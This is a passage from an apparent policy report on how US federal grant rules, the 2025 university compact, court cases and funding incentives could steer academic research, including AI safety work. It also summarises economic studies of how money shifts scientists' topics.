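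The universities and scientific societies object most strongly to the demotion of peer review. *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) cites experts who say the rule would undercut the system that has let American science flourish. Research!America argues that sudden cancellations would especially damage studies that scientists cannot pause and restart, and that uncertainty about what is allowed would make scientists avoid whole subjects. These critics depend on the present system, so their forecasts are not neutral, though surveys of researchers partly support the fear of self-censorship. Universities also dislike the rule's limits on foreign collaboration and its preference for institutions with low overheads.

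The accountability argument is stronger for choosing programmes than for choosing projects. Congress and the president can decide in public to spend more on interpretability and less on something else, and voters can judge the decision. When an appointee rejects one proposal out of thousands, hardly anyone outside the university will notice, and the appointee may have no reason to explain the decision. The Mansfield Amendment was a clumsy test, but Congress wrote it, auditors checked how officials applied it, and Congress softened it when it seemed to be doing harm. Political review under the OMB rule would give auditors much less to examine.

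Appointees would not necessarily be hostile to AI safety, and an applicant could, for example, quote the White House's AI Action Plan in support of a proposal. An appointee might even approve a proposal that conventional reviewers had marked down as too strange, much as ARPA's managers did in the 1960s. But government priorities can change before a research project ends. In about 18 months, half the length of a three-year grant, the government dropped the phrase "AI safety", made three of the field's main subjects national priorities and renamed the whole technology. ARPA's managers also gave researchers years of security, whereas the OMB rule would let officials withdraw support at any time.

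### Comments, delay and the position in December 2026

OMB received at least 164,000 comments on the proposal, many of them critical, according to Knott (2026) in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) put the number at almost half a million. The difference may come from how each source counted mass mailings. OMB is supposed to review and respond to the comments before it issues a final rule. Opponents have already threatened to sue.

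OMB had planned for the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, in time for the new financial year. Congress blocked it in September with support from both parties, so it was still a proposal in early December. The block expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Congress had not yet decided in mid-November, when Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it'll continue to block the administration's planned* (2026) interviewed Sam Berger of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group. Berger wanted Congress to include a range of grant safeguards in its next spending law.

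A block on OMB does not fully restrain other agencies. Knott reports that on 5 November more than 100 organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science and an association of leading research universities, complained to Congress that agencies were copying the rule while it was on hold. They wrote in their letter that NSF and the Education Department had proposed matching rules, and that NASA and three other departments had tried to put parts of OMB's text into their grant policies. The organisations saw this as a threat to Congress's control of federal spending, whichever party holds the White House.

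NSF has withdrawn its version and will wait for OMB, but it has lost some of its protection against political pressure in other ways. Quinn (2026) reports in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* that the White House has dismissed the National Science Board, the oversight body that had endorsed competition judged by expert review. NIH has proposed giving peer review a smaller role in its awards. Quinn adds that Congress has repeatedly refused to cut research budgets as deeply as the president asked, so the administration has turned to changing what the money pays for.

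An NSF grant awarded this month for the test-tampering study would still include the older termination clause. If NSF later cancelled the grant because the agency's priorities had changed, the scientist's university could cite the Massachusetts ruling against using the clause that way. The university would then have to decide whether the three-year grant was worth a lawsuit that might also take three years.

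## The 2025 compact and the legal limits on conditions

In October 2025 the Trump administration offered nine universities better access to federal research money if they changed how they handled admissions, hiring, tuition and campus life. It called the offer the Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education.

A condition on a whole university can cost an alignment researcher a grant because of a decision in the admissions office. Such conditions existed before the compact. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and since 1988 the rule has covered a whole university if any part of it receives a federal grant. But Congress also limited how agencies can use this power, and the compact had none of those limits. Before an agency cuts off money under Title VI, it must seek voluntary compliance, offer a hearing and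 report to Congress, and the cut may affect only the programme in which it found discrimination.

### The offer and the demands

The White House offered the compact to MIT, Brown, Dartmouth, Vanderbilt, the University of Pennsylvania, the University of Southern California and the state universities of Arizona, Texas and Virginia. The law firm Steptoe's *White House Looks to Seize Control of Higher Education Policy* reports that officials chose them as "good actors". The nine universities had until 20 October to comment and until 21 November to decide. In mid-October the administration extended the offer to every college in the country.

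Universities that signed would get "substantial and meaningful federal grants" and, where feasible, higher payments for overheads. But Ropes & Gray's *White House Invites Nine Universities to Enter Compact* (2025) points out that the document did not make clear how a preference in the grant process would work. Officials might have favoured a signatory only when two proposals were equally good, or funded a signatory's weak proposal over a strong one from elsewhere, which would have affected science far more.

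It was also unclear what a university would lose by refusing. A White House official said that federal funding would not be limited to signatories. But the introduction to the U.S. government's *Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education* (2025) allowed universities to follow other values only if they chose "to forego federal benefits". Its list of those benefits included research funding, student loans, visas and tax treatment.

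Signatories to the compact would have had to ignore race, sex, nationality and political views in admissions, require standardised tests and freeze tuition for American students for five years. Foreign students could have made up no more than 15 per cent of undergraduates. Universities would also have had to seek a broad range of viewpoints in every department, and to change or abolish units that "purposefully punish, belittle, and even spark violence against conservative ideas".

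Very little of this concerned research. The compact did not require scientists to study or avoid any topic, and it required a policy protecting academic freedom in research. The limit on foreign students did not apply to doctoral students, who do much of the work in AI laboratories. However, universities would have had to screen all foreign students for hostility to American values.

Two of the demands could still have affected an AI safety group. Under the institutional neutrality rule, university centres and institutes could comment on political events only if the events directly affected the university. An AI safety centre could probably not have endorsed a bill to regulate AI developers, although its researchers could have done so in their own names. The viewpoint rule prohibited any single ideology from dominating, "both along political and other relevant lines", but did not specify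 the other lines. An unsympathetic official might have applied that rule to a research group whose members all believed that advanced AI was dangerous.

### Yearly certification and repayment

Each year, a university's president, provost and head of admissions would have had to certify that it was following the compact. The university would also have had to poll its staff and students anonymously on its performance and publish the results. The Justice Department would have reviewed compliance. A university that broke the agreement wilfully or through negligence would have lost its benefits for at least a year, and for at least two years after a later violation.

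A university that violated the compact would also have had to return all the money the government had advanced during the year of the violation. If a university received $400 million in federal research money in a year and the Justice Department found that it had considered a forbidden factor in admissions, it would owe the full $400 million, including what the test-tampering team had already spent on salaries.

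Charitable funding would not have fully protected the team either, because private donors could demand back anything they had given in the same year. A charity that supported the team's work probably would not do this, but the university would have to plan for the possibility that other donors would.

Steptoe's lawyers thought the terms were too vague for a university to know whether it was complying. The Justice Department could apparently decide alone that a violation had occurred, and a false certification might lead to a separate fraud case. The government's promises were so vague that a signatory would have struggled to enforce them. Governor Gavin Newsom also threatened to withdraw state funding from any California university that signed.

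### The administration's case

Supporters of the compact think the public should get something in return for federal funding. The America First Policy Institute's *Creating a New Compact for Academic Excellence in Higher Education* (2026) puts taxpayers' investment in colleges and universities at more than $200 billion, and praises the administration for being open about what it expects from them. Shires (2026), writing for the same institute, argues that universities have lost the public's confidence and must show that they serve the public interest to regain it. In *Why Universities Should Welcome (and Sign) Trump's Compact*, Peter Wood (2025) thought the compact could halt the decline of higher education. Wood is president of the National Association of Scholars, which campaigns against political bias in universities.

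This case has some force, because nobody is entitled to a research grant and governments have long expected universities to obey rules that have nothing to do with science. Some of the demands were also ordinary. MIT already required standardised tests, and only about 10 per cent of its undergraduates came from abroad.

A bargain needs clear terms on both sides, but the compact was specific mainly about what universities would owe. It also bypassed Congress, which decides what research money is for. Voters who wanted the tuition freeze it called for could have asked their representatives to pass a law.

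### The replies

MIT was the first to refuse the compact, on 10 October. Its president, Sally Kornbluth, told the Education Secretary, Linda McMahon, that some of the principles would restrict free expression and the university's independence. Her more basic objection was that "scientific funding should be based on scientific merit alone" (Kornbluth, in *Regarding the Compact*).

Brown, Penn, Southern California, Virginia and Dartmouth refused over the next eight days. Virginia's interim president, Paul Mahoney, wrote that judging research on anything but merit would "undermine the integrity of vital, sometimes lifesaving, research", as quoted in Eos' *Universities Reject Trump Funding Deal*. Brown objected that the compact would have changed some terms of the settlement it had reached with the administration in July.

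Funding for American science has never depended on merit alone. In the 1960s ARPA supported MIT's Project MAC because Licklider trusted the researchers and could justify their work as command and control research. A relevance test like the one in the Mansfield Amendment also rejects excellent research. Kornbluth's argument is more convincing as a claim that the reasons for funding a project should relate to the project. An official who prefers robustness to pure mathematics is at least choosing between kinds of knowledge. A preference for compact signatories would have favored one robustness proposal over another because of its university's tuition fees, and the public would have got worse robustness research.

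The other three universities were less definite. Arizona had "not agreed to the terms" but had sent a statement of its own principles, and Vanderbilt said the administration had only asked it for comments. The chair of the Texas university system's board said Texas was "honored" to be chosen. Wood reported in late October that Texas had accepted, but Steptoe listed its decision as pending.

A few institutions outside the original nine showed interest in signing. New College of Florida, a small public liberal arts college whose board Governor Ron DeSantis had remade in 2023, was the first to offer. Valley Forge Military College in Pennsylvania also volunteered, and Saint Augustine's University, a historically Black institution in North Carolina, expressed interest but had reservations about some terms. None is a major research university, so a preference in research grants would have been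 worth little to them.

The compact never took effect. *Department of Education Issues National Call to Action for Campuses* (2026), published by ACE, the main association of American colleges, calls it "unsuccessful". The compact shows how a government can try to use research money as leverage over a university. It set few terms about research topics, and no research university is known to have operated under it, so it is not evidence that any research changed direction.

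### The letter of August 2026

The administration tried again on 3 August 2026 without offering money. In the U.S. Department of Education's *A National Call to Action to University Presidents and Governing Boards* (2026), McMahon invited every college to publish its commitments on its website before the end of the year. She asked seven groups of questions, most on subjects the compact had covered.

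| | Compact, October 2025 | Letter, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What universities would do | Sign a binding agreement | Publish a statement |
| Reward | Priority for grants | None |
| Penalty | Loss of benefits and repayment | None stated |
| Judge of compliance | Justice Department | Nobody named |
| Direction of research | Almost nothing | Service to American economic and security needs |

The letter deals more with the direction of research than the compact did. McMahon wrote that putting American interests first meant "orienting the research enterprise to support the country's economic and security needs". She also asked how universities would keep foreign governments from influencing research and ensure that it served the people who paid for it.

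A university with an AI safety group could answer these questions without changing its research. It might describe the test-tampering study as a contribution to national security, much as Colorado's researchers could relabel their existing work to suit AI Forge. Here the university's administration would do the relabelling, perhaps without the scientists' knowledge. Redirection would be more likely if the university later used its published commitments to decide which groups could hire.

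Officials told universities at a briefing on 19 August that the letter was "not attached to any kind of funding carrot or funding stick". They added that the department would still hold institutions accountable in other ways, and that those that refused to take part would be "recommitting to a broken status quo". Steptoe's *New Call to Action Seeks Alignment Between Institutions and Department of Education* therefore advised universities to consider the risks of not responding. Responding was also risky, because the government or a private party could sue over a statement that proved false.

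The department had consulted more widely this time, including with the Association of American Universities, and several colleges had replied by the time of the briefing. AGB's *A Call for Unity* (2026) urged universities to see the letter, despite its softer tone, as an attempt to "divide and weaken higher education". Whether the letter affects research depends partly on how agencies treat universities that ignore it, which will not be clear until after the deadline.

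### Settlements with individual universities

The administration was much more successful with universities whose funding it had already frozen. Columbia and Brown, which it had accused of failing to protect Jewish students, both reached agreements in July 2025. Ocean State Media's *Exactly what is in the Ivy League deals with the Trump administration* puts Columbia's payment at more than $200 million. Brown paid the government nothing, according to Axios' *Trump administration sharpens framework for university funding settlements* (2025), but promised $50 million over ten years to groups that train workers in Rhode Island.

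Cornell followed in November, agreeing to pay the government $30 million and spend another $30 million on research that would benefit American farmers. In return, it recovered $250 million in frozen research funds. Its president presented the settlement as a way to preserve academic freedom, while McMahon welcomed it as a "transformative commitment" to end divisive diversity policies (*Cornell University makes a deal, but not a compact*).

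Cornell's settlement is one of the few university settlements to specify a research subject, in this case farming. The requirement may not have changed much, because Cornell already had one of the country's largest agricultural colleges and could have counted work it was planning anyway. No evidence indicates that any of the three settlements changed what AI researchers studied.

These universities accepted terms that others refused in the compact, partly because they had much more to lose. A university that turned down the compact gave up an undefined preference in future competitions, while one with frozen grants still had to pay laboratory staff every month from reserves that would eventually run out. Taking away money that a university has already committed to salaries creates far more pressure than offering the same amount as a bonus, even if the demands are identical.

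### Three Supreme Court cases

American law limits this kind of pressure through the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which bars the government from using a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. The doctrine applies even to benefits that nobody has a right to receive. For instance, a public college may not refuse to renew a teacher's contract because the teacher criticised the college's governors, even if the teacher has no right to renewal.

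Every funding programme favours some speech over other speech. A government that pays for anti-smoking advertisements does not have to pay for cigarette advertisements. The Supreme Court has defined the legal limits on funding conditions mostly in three cases.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the family planning case that the government cited against Stanford, the Court voted five to four to uphold the ban on discussing abortion because the ban restricted the funded project and not the organisation. A clinic could still offer abortion counselling with other money if it kept that work physically and financially separate from the funded project.

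*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned a funding condition that covered the whole university. Many law schools had kept military recruiters off campus because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded with a law that denied certain federal funds to a university if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. A group of law schools argued that this forced them to support a policy they opposed.

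The Court unanimously disagreed. Congress could have directly ordered universities to admit recruiters under its power to raise armies, so it could also make access a condition of funding. The law controlled what the schools did and left them free to criticise the military. The Constitution would therefore not necessarily prevent an unrelated physics laboratory from losing its grant because of a law school's recruitment policy.

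The government lost the third case, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required organisations that took federal money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that this would make it harder to work with sex workers, who were at high risk of infection. The Court struck down the condition by six votes to two. It held that Congress could refuse to pay for the promotion of prostitution but could not make a group profess the government's view as its own, because that would also affect what the group said with private money.

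Under the three cases, the government has wide freedom to choose what it pays for but much less freedom to control what a recipient says elsewhere. The Court admitted in the 2013 case that the boundary was not always clear, but warned that it would not let an agency evade it by defining a programme so broadly that it covered all of a recipient's speech.

### Was the compact unconstitutional?

Some of the compact's demands would probably have been constitutional under *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*. Universities already had to disclose foreign gifts and obey the laws against discrimination and money laundering, so making these duties a condition of funding would not have taken away any right.

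The demands about speech were different because the government could not directly order a private university to keep silent on political events or rebalance the opinions of its professors. In *A Brief Legal Analysis of the Department of Education's Proposed Compact*, Shanor and Mayeri (2025) call the neutrality rule about as clear an unconstitutional condition on speech as one could imagine. They taught at Penn, one of the nine universities, and openly argued for rejecting the compact, but their reasoning on this point follows closely from the 2013 case. The rule would have barred a university from speaking officially on subjects unrelated to any federal grant.

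Their argument about coercion is less certain. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government could not threaten states with the loss of about 10 per cent of their budgets to make them expand health insurance for the poor. Shanor and Mayeri point out that federal money makes up more than 20 per cent of Penn's academic budget and nearly half of MIT's. But they acknowledge that the Court has never decided whether this limit protects private universities. The comparison also depends on whether universities that refused would lose their existing funding, which the compact's introduction implied but the White House official denied.

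Shanor and Mayeri also argue that the president had no authority to impose such terms, whatever their content. Congress had authorised the conditions on military recruiters and HIV programmes by statute, but no statute tied research grants to tuition freezes or the political balance of a department. No major university signed the compact, so no court had to decide these questions as they applied to it.

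### Harvard in court

Harvard's dispute with the administration led to a court ruling, whereas the compact did not. On 11 April 2025, three federal agencies sent the university a list of conditions for keeping its funding. Harvard would have to hire an outside auditor to check that every department had a diversity of viewpoints, then recruit enough new professors and students to correct any imbalance. It would also have to reduce the power of students, untenured staff and professors "more committed to activism than scholarship". The government would check compliance until at least the end of 2028.

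Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the administration froze $2.2 billion in grants, and later began to terminate them. Nearly all of the frozen money, about $2.17 billion, was for medical research under 658 NIH grants. NSF separately ended six awards that month, worth about $3.3 million.

Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, ruled for Harvard and a group of academic unions on 3 September. The administration had justified the freeze as a response to antisemitism, which Harvard's task force agreed was a serious problem on campus. But officials had identified no specific incidents in their letters, held no hearing and sent no report to Congress (Burroughs, *Memorandum and Order*, 2025). ACE (2025), which had filed a brief in the case, reports that she found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and imposed unconstitutional conditions. The *Judgment* permanently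 barred the government from enforcing the freeze, the terminations or the conditions attached to them (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2025).

The ruling contains some of the best evidence that pressure on a whole university can affect which questions its researchers study. Burroughs found that members of the academic unions had felt forced to drop some subjects from their research and discussions, or at least to word them carefully, to improve their chances of keeping their funding. Only dropping a subject clearly redirects research, since careful wording may just relabel the same work. She did not estimate how many people had done either, because she only had to decide whether the unions had suffered enough harm to sue. Her evidence came from the unions' own members, and the parts of the ruling that describe it do not mention AI research.

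Losing grants also harmed researchers in ways that replacement money could not fix. Junior professors told the court that they needed federal grants to win tenure, because a grant shows that other scientists have judged their work good. A university that replaces a lost grant with its own funds can keep the experiments going, but it cannot give the professor that credential.

The government appealed in December 2025, after Harvard had received most of the money it was owed, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Appeals Order Restoring $2.7 Billion in Funding to Harvard*. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, heard the case on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, argued that there was "no First Amendment right to money" and that only the Court of Federal Claims could hear cases about terminated grants (The Harvard Crimson's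 *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026)).

Velchik was right that Harvard had no constitutional right to a grant, but the unconstitutional conditions doctrine does not require one. His argument about which court could hear the case is more serious. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, saw no reason why an ordinary court could rule on the freeze but not on the terminations that followed it. "There was no investigation," Judge Sandra Lynch told Velchik. "There was simply an announcement." She seemed to suspect that the government was avoiding the main question.

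The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it accepts the government's argument, it will disagree with the Ninth Circuit, which let University of California researchers bring free speech claims over cancelled grants in an ordinary court. The Supreme Court would then have more reason to take up the question it declined in November.

### A funder that pays only for certain safety topics

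The doctrine offers little protection against the most common condition on AI safety research, a list of approved topics. If an agency pays for interpretability but not for research on how governments could halt a dangerous AI project, it has chosen which subject to fund, as officials did in *Rust*. A scientist who wants to study the second topic can look for money elsewhere. The same reasoning probably applies to AI Forge's list of challenges, including its assumption that the military benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks.

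An agency would have a weaker legal case if it tried to control the rest of the scientist's work. The table applies the cases to some hypothetical conditions.

| Condition on an AI safety grant | Closest case | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The programme pays only for interpretability | *Rust* | Lawful |
| The university must give military recruiters equal access | *FAIR* | Lawful |
| The laboratory must adopt a policy in favour of rapid AI development | *Alliance for Open Society* | Unlawful |
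| The laboratory may not call for an AI pause in work that a charity pays for | *Alliance for Open Society* | Unlawful |
| The agency rejects interpretability proposals from scientists who have called for a pause | The University of California case | Probably unlawful, but hard to prove |

The last condition is the most worrying in practice because an agency could impose it without writing it down. An agency can also favour an opinion through its choice of topic. Suppose it funds research on the benefits of AI agents in government but not on their dangers. A critic could say the agency is paying for favourable findings, even if officials describe the decision as a choice of subject. A court would probably accept the officials' description if the programme funded work on an open question, such as how much time the agents save, and let researchers publish whatever they found. It should be more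 suspicious if the agency funded studies of both benefits and dangers but approved only applicants who expected favourable results.

Even a clear right to use other money can be expensive to exercise. The clinics in *Rust* had to keep their abortion work physically separate from their government-funded work. Under a similar rule, an AI laboratory might need separate computers, accounts and perhaps staff for its government-funded and charity-funded projects, even if both studied the same model. A large university could afford this more easily than a small group, and some scientists would drop the project that the government disliked. The right would also be of little use if no charity or company wanted to fund that project.

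The doctrine also does not protect foreign organisations working abroad. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled on the HIV programme again and held that such organisations had no First Amendment rights. An American agency funding an international evaluation of AI systems could therefore probably demand a pledge from a partner laboratory in Toronto that it could not demand from one in Boston.

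## How far money moves researchers: the measurements

Economists measure how funding affects science by comparing researchers who received an offer or faced a restriction with similar researchers who did not. They need this comparison because a scientist who wins money for a topic might have studied it anyway. If an agency gives robustness grants to ten people who already study robustness, their later papers will match its priorities even though the grants changed nobody's topic. Glantz and Albers thought most defence contracts at Stanford worked this way.

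The best measurements come from medicine, energy and aerospace engineering, and none of the studies below covers AI.

### The price of a small change in topic

NIH runs open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost any health research, and targeted calls, which set aside money for particular topics. A scientist who dislikes a targeted call can apply to an open competition instead. The economist Kyle Myers used this choice to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction.

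In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared the text of each funding call with the earlier papers of scientists who might have applied. The software gave a high similarity score when the call and the papers repeatedly used the same rare terms. Across more than 20 million scientist-call pairs, the average chance that the scientist would apply was about one in 1,800.

Similarity affected a scientist's chance of applying much more than money did. In one version of the model, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by about 17 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the closest 1 per cent of scientists was roughly 100 times that of being at the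 80th percentile.

Myers's main estimate is that a scientist needs about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra cost at $1 million a year and describes the change in research direction as "a qualitatively small difference".

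An example in the study's appendix shows how small a change in topic one standard deviation is. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project. A vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that the virologist would need four times the expected funding to find that project as attractive as the dengue trial. Both projects are vaccine research in monkeys, so a move to another branch of biology would presumably take far more funding.

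Scientists have good reasons to require a lot of money before they change topic. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, and a scientist who switches also loses some of the value of years of specialised knowledge. Many also prefer their own subject.

The estimate may partly reflect the kind of topic NIH chose. Its staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's funding, which often meant subjects that scientists had neglected. Some of the fourfold increase may therefore compensate scientists for working on an unattractive topic, regardless of how far it is from their own.

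Because the similarity score compares words, it also can't fully distinguish researchers who changed their work from those who relabelled it. An applicant who describes familiar experiments in the language of a funding call will seem to have moved towards it. If many did this, Myers's figure would understate how much money it takes to change what researchers study. According to ACSH, a science advocacy group that summarised the research, many scientists returned to their main interests when the award ended, though someone who had only borrowed the funder's vocabulary would have looked much the same.

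Targeted money may still be well spent. Myers found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, and that their productivity might more than cover the extra cost.

### A worked illustration for machine learning

Myers's estimate can only roughly illustrate what a funder might have to offer a machine-learning group, because it comes from biomedicine and nobody has measured the distances between AI topics in the same way.

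Suppose a group studies how tiny changes to photographs fool image-recognition systems. Its usual next proposal has a one-in-four chance of winning $400,000 a year, so its expected funding is $100,000 a year. If the required amount quadruples with every standard deviation of distance from its usual project, the group needs $100,000 × 4^*d* in expected annual funding to switch to a project *d* standard deviations away.

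| Next project | Assumed distance | Expected funding needed per year | Award needed at one-in-four odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More work on image recognition | 0 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Attacks on a chatbot's safeguards | 0.5 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Mathematical proofs about debate between AI systems | 2 | $1.6 million | $6.4 million |

A funder could draw the group into the nearby topic without offering a larger award, by doubling the group's chance of success to one in two. For the distant topic, even a guaranteed award would have to be worth $1.6 million a year, four times what the group usually asks for.

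The figure for the distant topic is much less reliable, because Myers estimated the price of small moves. If each standard deviation instead added the same $300,000, the distant topic would require $700,000. A machine-learning group might also require less than either figure, since it can often reuse its computers and software where a biologist would need a new laboratory. A group with no training in the relevant mathematics might refuse to switch for any amount of money.

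Under the same assumptions, AI Forge's largest award, $1.5 million for one year, would attract the group to the nearby topic if the chance of winning were at least about one in seven. It would fall just short for the distant topic even if DARPA guaranteed the award. The Alignment Project offered up to £1 million and funded 60 of more than 800 applications. At those odds, the largest grant had an expected value of less than £75,000 over the whole project for an average applicant. The programme was probably much better at attracting people who already wanted to do alignment research than at persuading others to start.

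Strong applicants had better odds than that, and the first application was only a few pages long, so many outsiders may have thought it worth trying. But the calculation shows why a large maximum award can have little influence on which topics researchers choose when hardly anyone wins it. Raising the success rate in a neglected area could influence that choice as much as raising the size of the grants.

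### Do some agencies move researchers further?

How an agency chooses projects also seems to affect how far its money shifts what researchers study. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) studied scientists with grants from NSF and the US Department of Energy. They measured how closely each scientist's papers resembled the grant's topic before and after the award, and compared the change with that of similar scientists.

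The funded scientists moved closer to the grant topic than the comparison group did. The effect was largest at the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which explicitly tries to bring new people into clean energy research, and smaller for NSF's general calls. Congress gave ARPA-E several features that set it apart from most federal funders, and the National Academies describe it as one of several government attempts to imitate DARPA.

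This evidence on ARPA-E is the closest to a test of AI Forge, which DARPA leads. It implies that a determined agency can change what academics publish, and that the same scientist would probably change less under an ordinary NSF grant. It does not show which of ARPA-E's features caused the change. The awards might have changed what scientists published because officials worked closely with the teams, because the calls were specific, or because the agency picked scientists who were ready for a change.

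That last possibility is the study's main weakness. A grant winner wanted to work on batteries enough to write a proposal, while a matched scientist with the same field and publication record may have had no wish to. Like Myers, Popp and colleagues compared texts, but they used published papers. Relabelling is harder in a paper than in a proposal because other specialists will read the methods and results, but authors can still adopt a funder's terms in the title and abstract.

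Early-career researchers may respond to funding more than established scientists do. In describing the project, the Sloan Foundation raised the possibility that early-career researchers without a settled agenda enter a field because federal money is available. A doctoral student who chooses robustness over computer graphics because a supervisor has a robustness grant gives up very little past work. The student also has no earlier papers, so a study that measures changes in research direction would miss the effect.

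### Long awards and short ones

Funders can also change research by relaxing their conditions. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised dropping the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it would almost certainly fail. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project anyway, knowing he would probably lose his funding if it had not worked before the grant came up for renewal. It worked, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the research in 2007.

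In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether longer, more flexible funding leads more scientists to take such risks. They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute funds people rather than specific projects. Its awards usually lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who were not renewed received two more years of money while they looked for another funder. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project and was hard to renew after a failure.

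Azoulay and colleagues compared the Hughes scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended mainly on funders such as NIH. They gave more weight to those who had most resembled the Hughes scientists before the Hughes appointments. They estimated that the Hughes award increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1 per cent in the life sciences.

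The Hughes scientists also failed more often, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before the award. This is evidence that the institute had not simply picked people who were about to succeed at everything. Their subjects changed too. The keywords on their papers were newer and overlapped about 10 per cent less with those on their earlier work.

That change looks like redirection, although the scientists chose the new direction themselves. The National Library of Medicine assigns the keywords, so authors could not alter them directly. Hughes scientists also had little reason to disguise their topics, because the institute did not require particular ones. When these scientists applied to NIH, reviewers scored their proposals more harshly than those of the comparison group. Reviewers may have disliked the unfamiliar ideas, or scientists with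 other money may have taken less care over the applications.

The study cannot show which part of the Hughes award mattered, because recipients got more time, more freedom, better feedback and generous budgets together. They did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH grant holders. The selection panel may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. An alignment funder that extended a grant from one year to five but kept monthly reviews and fixed deliverables could not assume it would get the same results.

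In a 2008 study of funding with a more practical purpose, Brent Goldfarb followed the careers of 221 university engineers who had received money from a NASA aerospace programme. Those who maintained a relationship with the agency later produced less academic work, measured by publications and citations, than those who did not.

NASA wanted results it could use, which are not always results that other academics want to read. The engineers may have published less because they spent more time on reports and designs for the agency, in which case the funding did shift their effort. But researchers whose academic work was already declining may also have found it easier to keep a practical sponsor than to win other grants. Relabelling is an unlikely explanation, since describing the same papers differently would not reduce their number. The study measured how much the engineers published, so it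 is weaker evidence about whether they changed their research questions.

### The stem-cell limits of 2001

In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, and scientists first isolated them by destroying embryos. Researchers could still create and study new lines with private or state money, as long as they kept that work separate from their federally funded research.

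This condition is unusually useful for measurement because scientists could not easily meet it by relabelling their work. Although a scientist can describe the same experiment as medicine or basic biology, renaming a new cell line does not make it an old one.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, identified 16 important early papers on the subject and counted the later papers that cited them, in the United States and abroad. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998. The two fields' methods were so different that a laboratory could not easily switch between them, and the government had placed no special limits on RNA interference.

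American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the level this comparison predicted. The gap was widest in 2002 and 2003, at about 59 per cent, and averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

The recovery came mostly from work shifting to private funding and foreign collaboration. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues also held up much better than papers by Americans alone, because the foreign partners often worked under looser rules.

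Displacement took time and money even where it succeeded. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the burden of setting up a second laboratory with new staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, told the magazine he was limiting his "effort in this field".

The policy may not have caused the whole decline. American output had already dropped in 2001, too early for most papers to reflect a rule announced that August. Furman and colleagues think that scientists were discouraged after the 2000 presidential election because they didn't know whether the new administration would fund the research at all. If so, a threatened condition can have an effect before it becomes a rule. The White House's proposed 2026 grant rule could be affecting applications in the same way, although Congress has blocked it.

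The study also could not track scientists who left the subject. A biologist who redirected their research to adult stem cells and stopped citing the 16 papers looked the same in the data as one who had retired. Furman and colleagues were concerned enough about such switches to reject other stem-cell research as their main comparison group.

### Words removed and topics dropped

In a study published in 2008, the sociologist Joanna Kempner asked scientists how they had responded to political pressure. In 2003 the House of Representatives narrowly rejected an attempt to cut off several NIH grants, most of them for research on sexual behaviour. Critics then circulated a much longer list of NIH-funded scientists whose work they considered a waste of money. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists whose grants had been attacked and surveyed about 80.

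About half of those surveyed said they now removed potentially controversial words from the titles and abstracts of their proposals. About a quarter said they had dropped whole topics from their research. Four respondents had made major career changes.

This survey separates relabelling from redirection more clearly than any of the economic studies, and relabelling was about twice as common. Still, a quarter is a large share of scientists to have redirected their research after a campaign that mostly produced bad publicity. Scientists were already deleting sensitive words two decades before NSF used keyword lists to find grants to cancel. The survey was small, had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. Scientists who had been publicly attacked were probably more cautious than their colleagues, and those who felt most strongly may have been more likely to reply.

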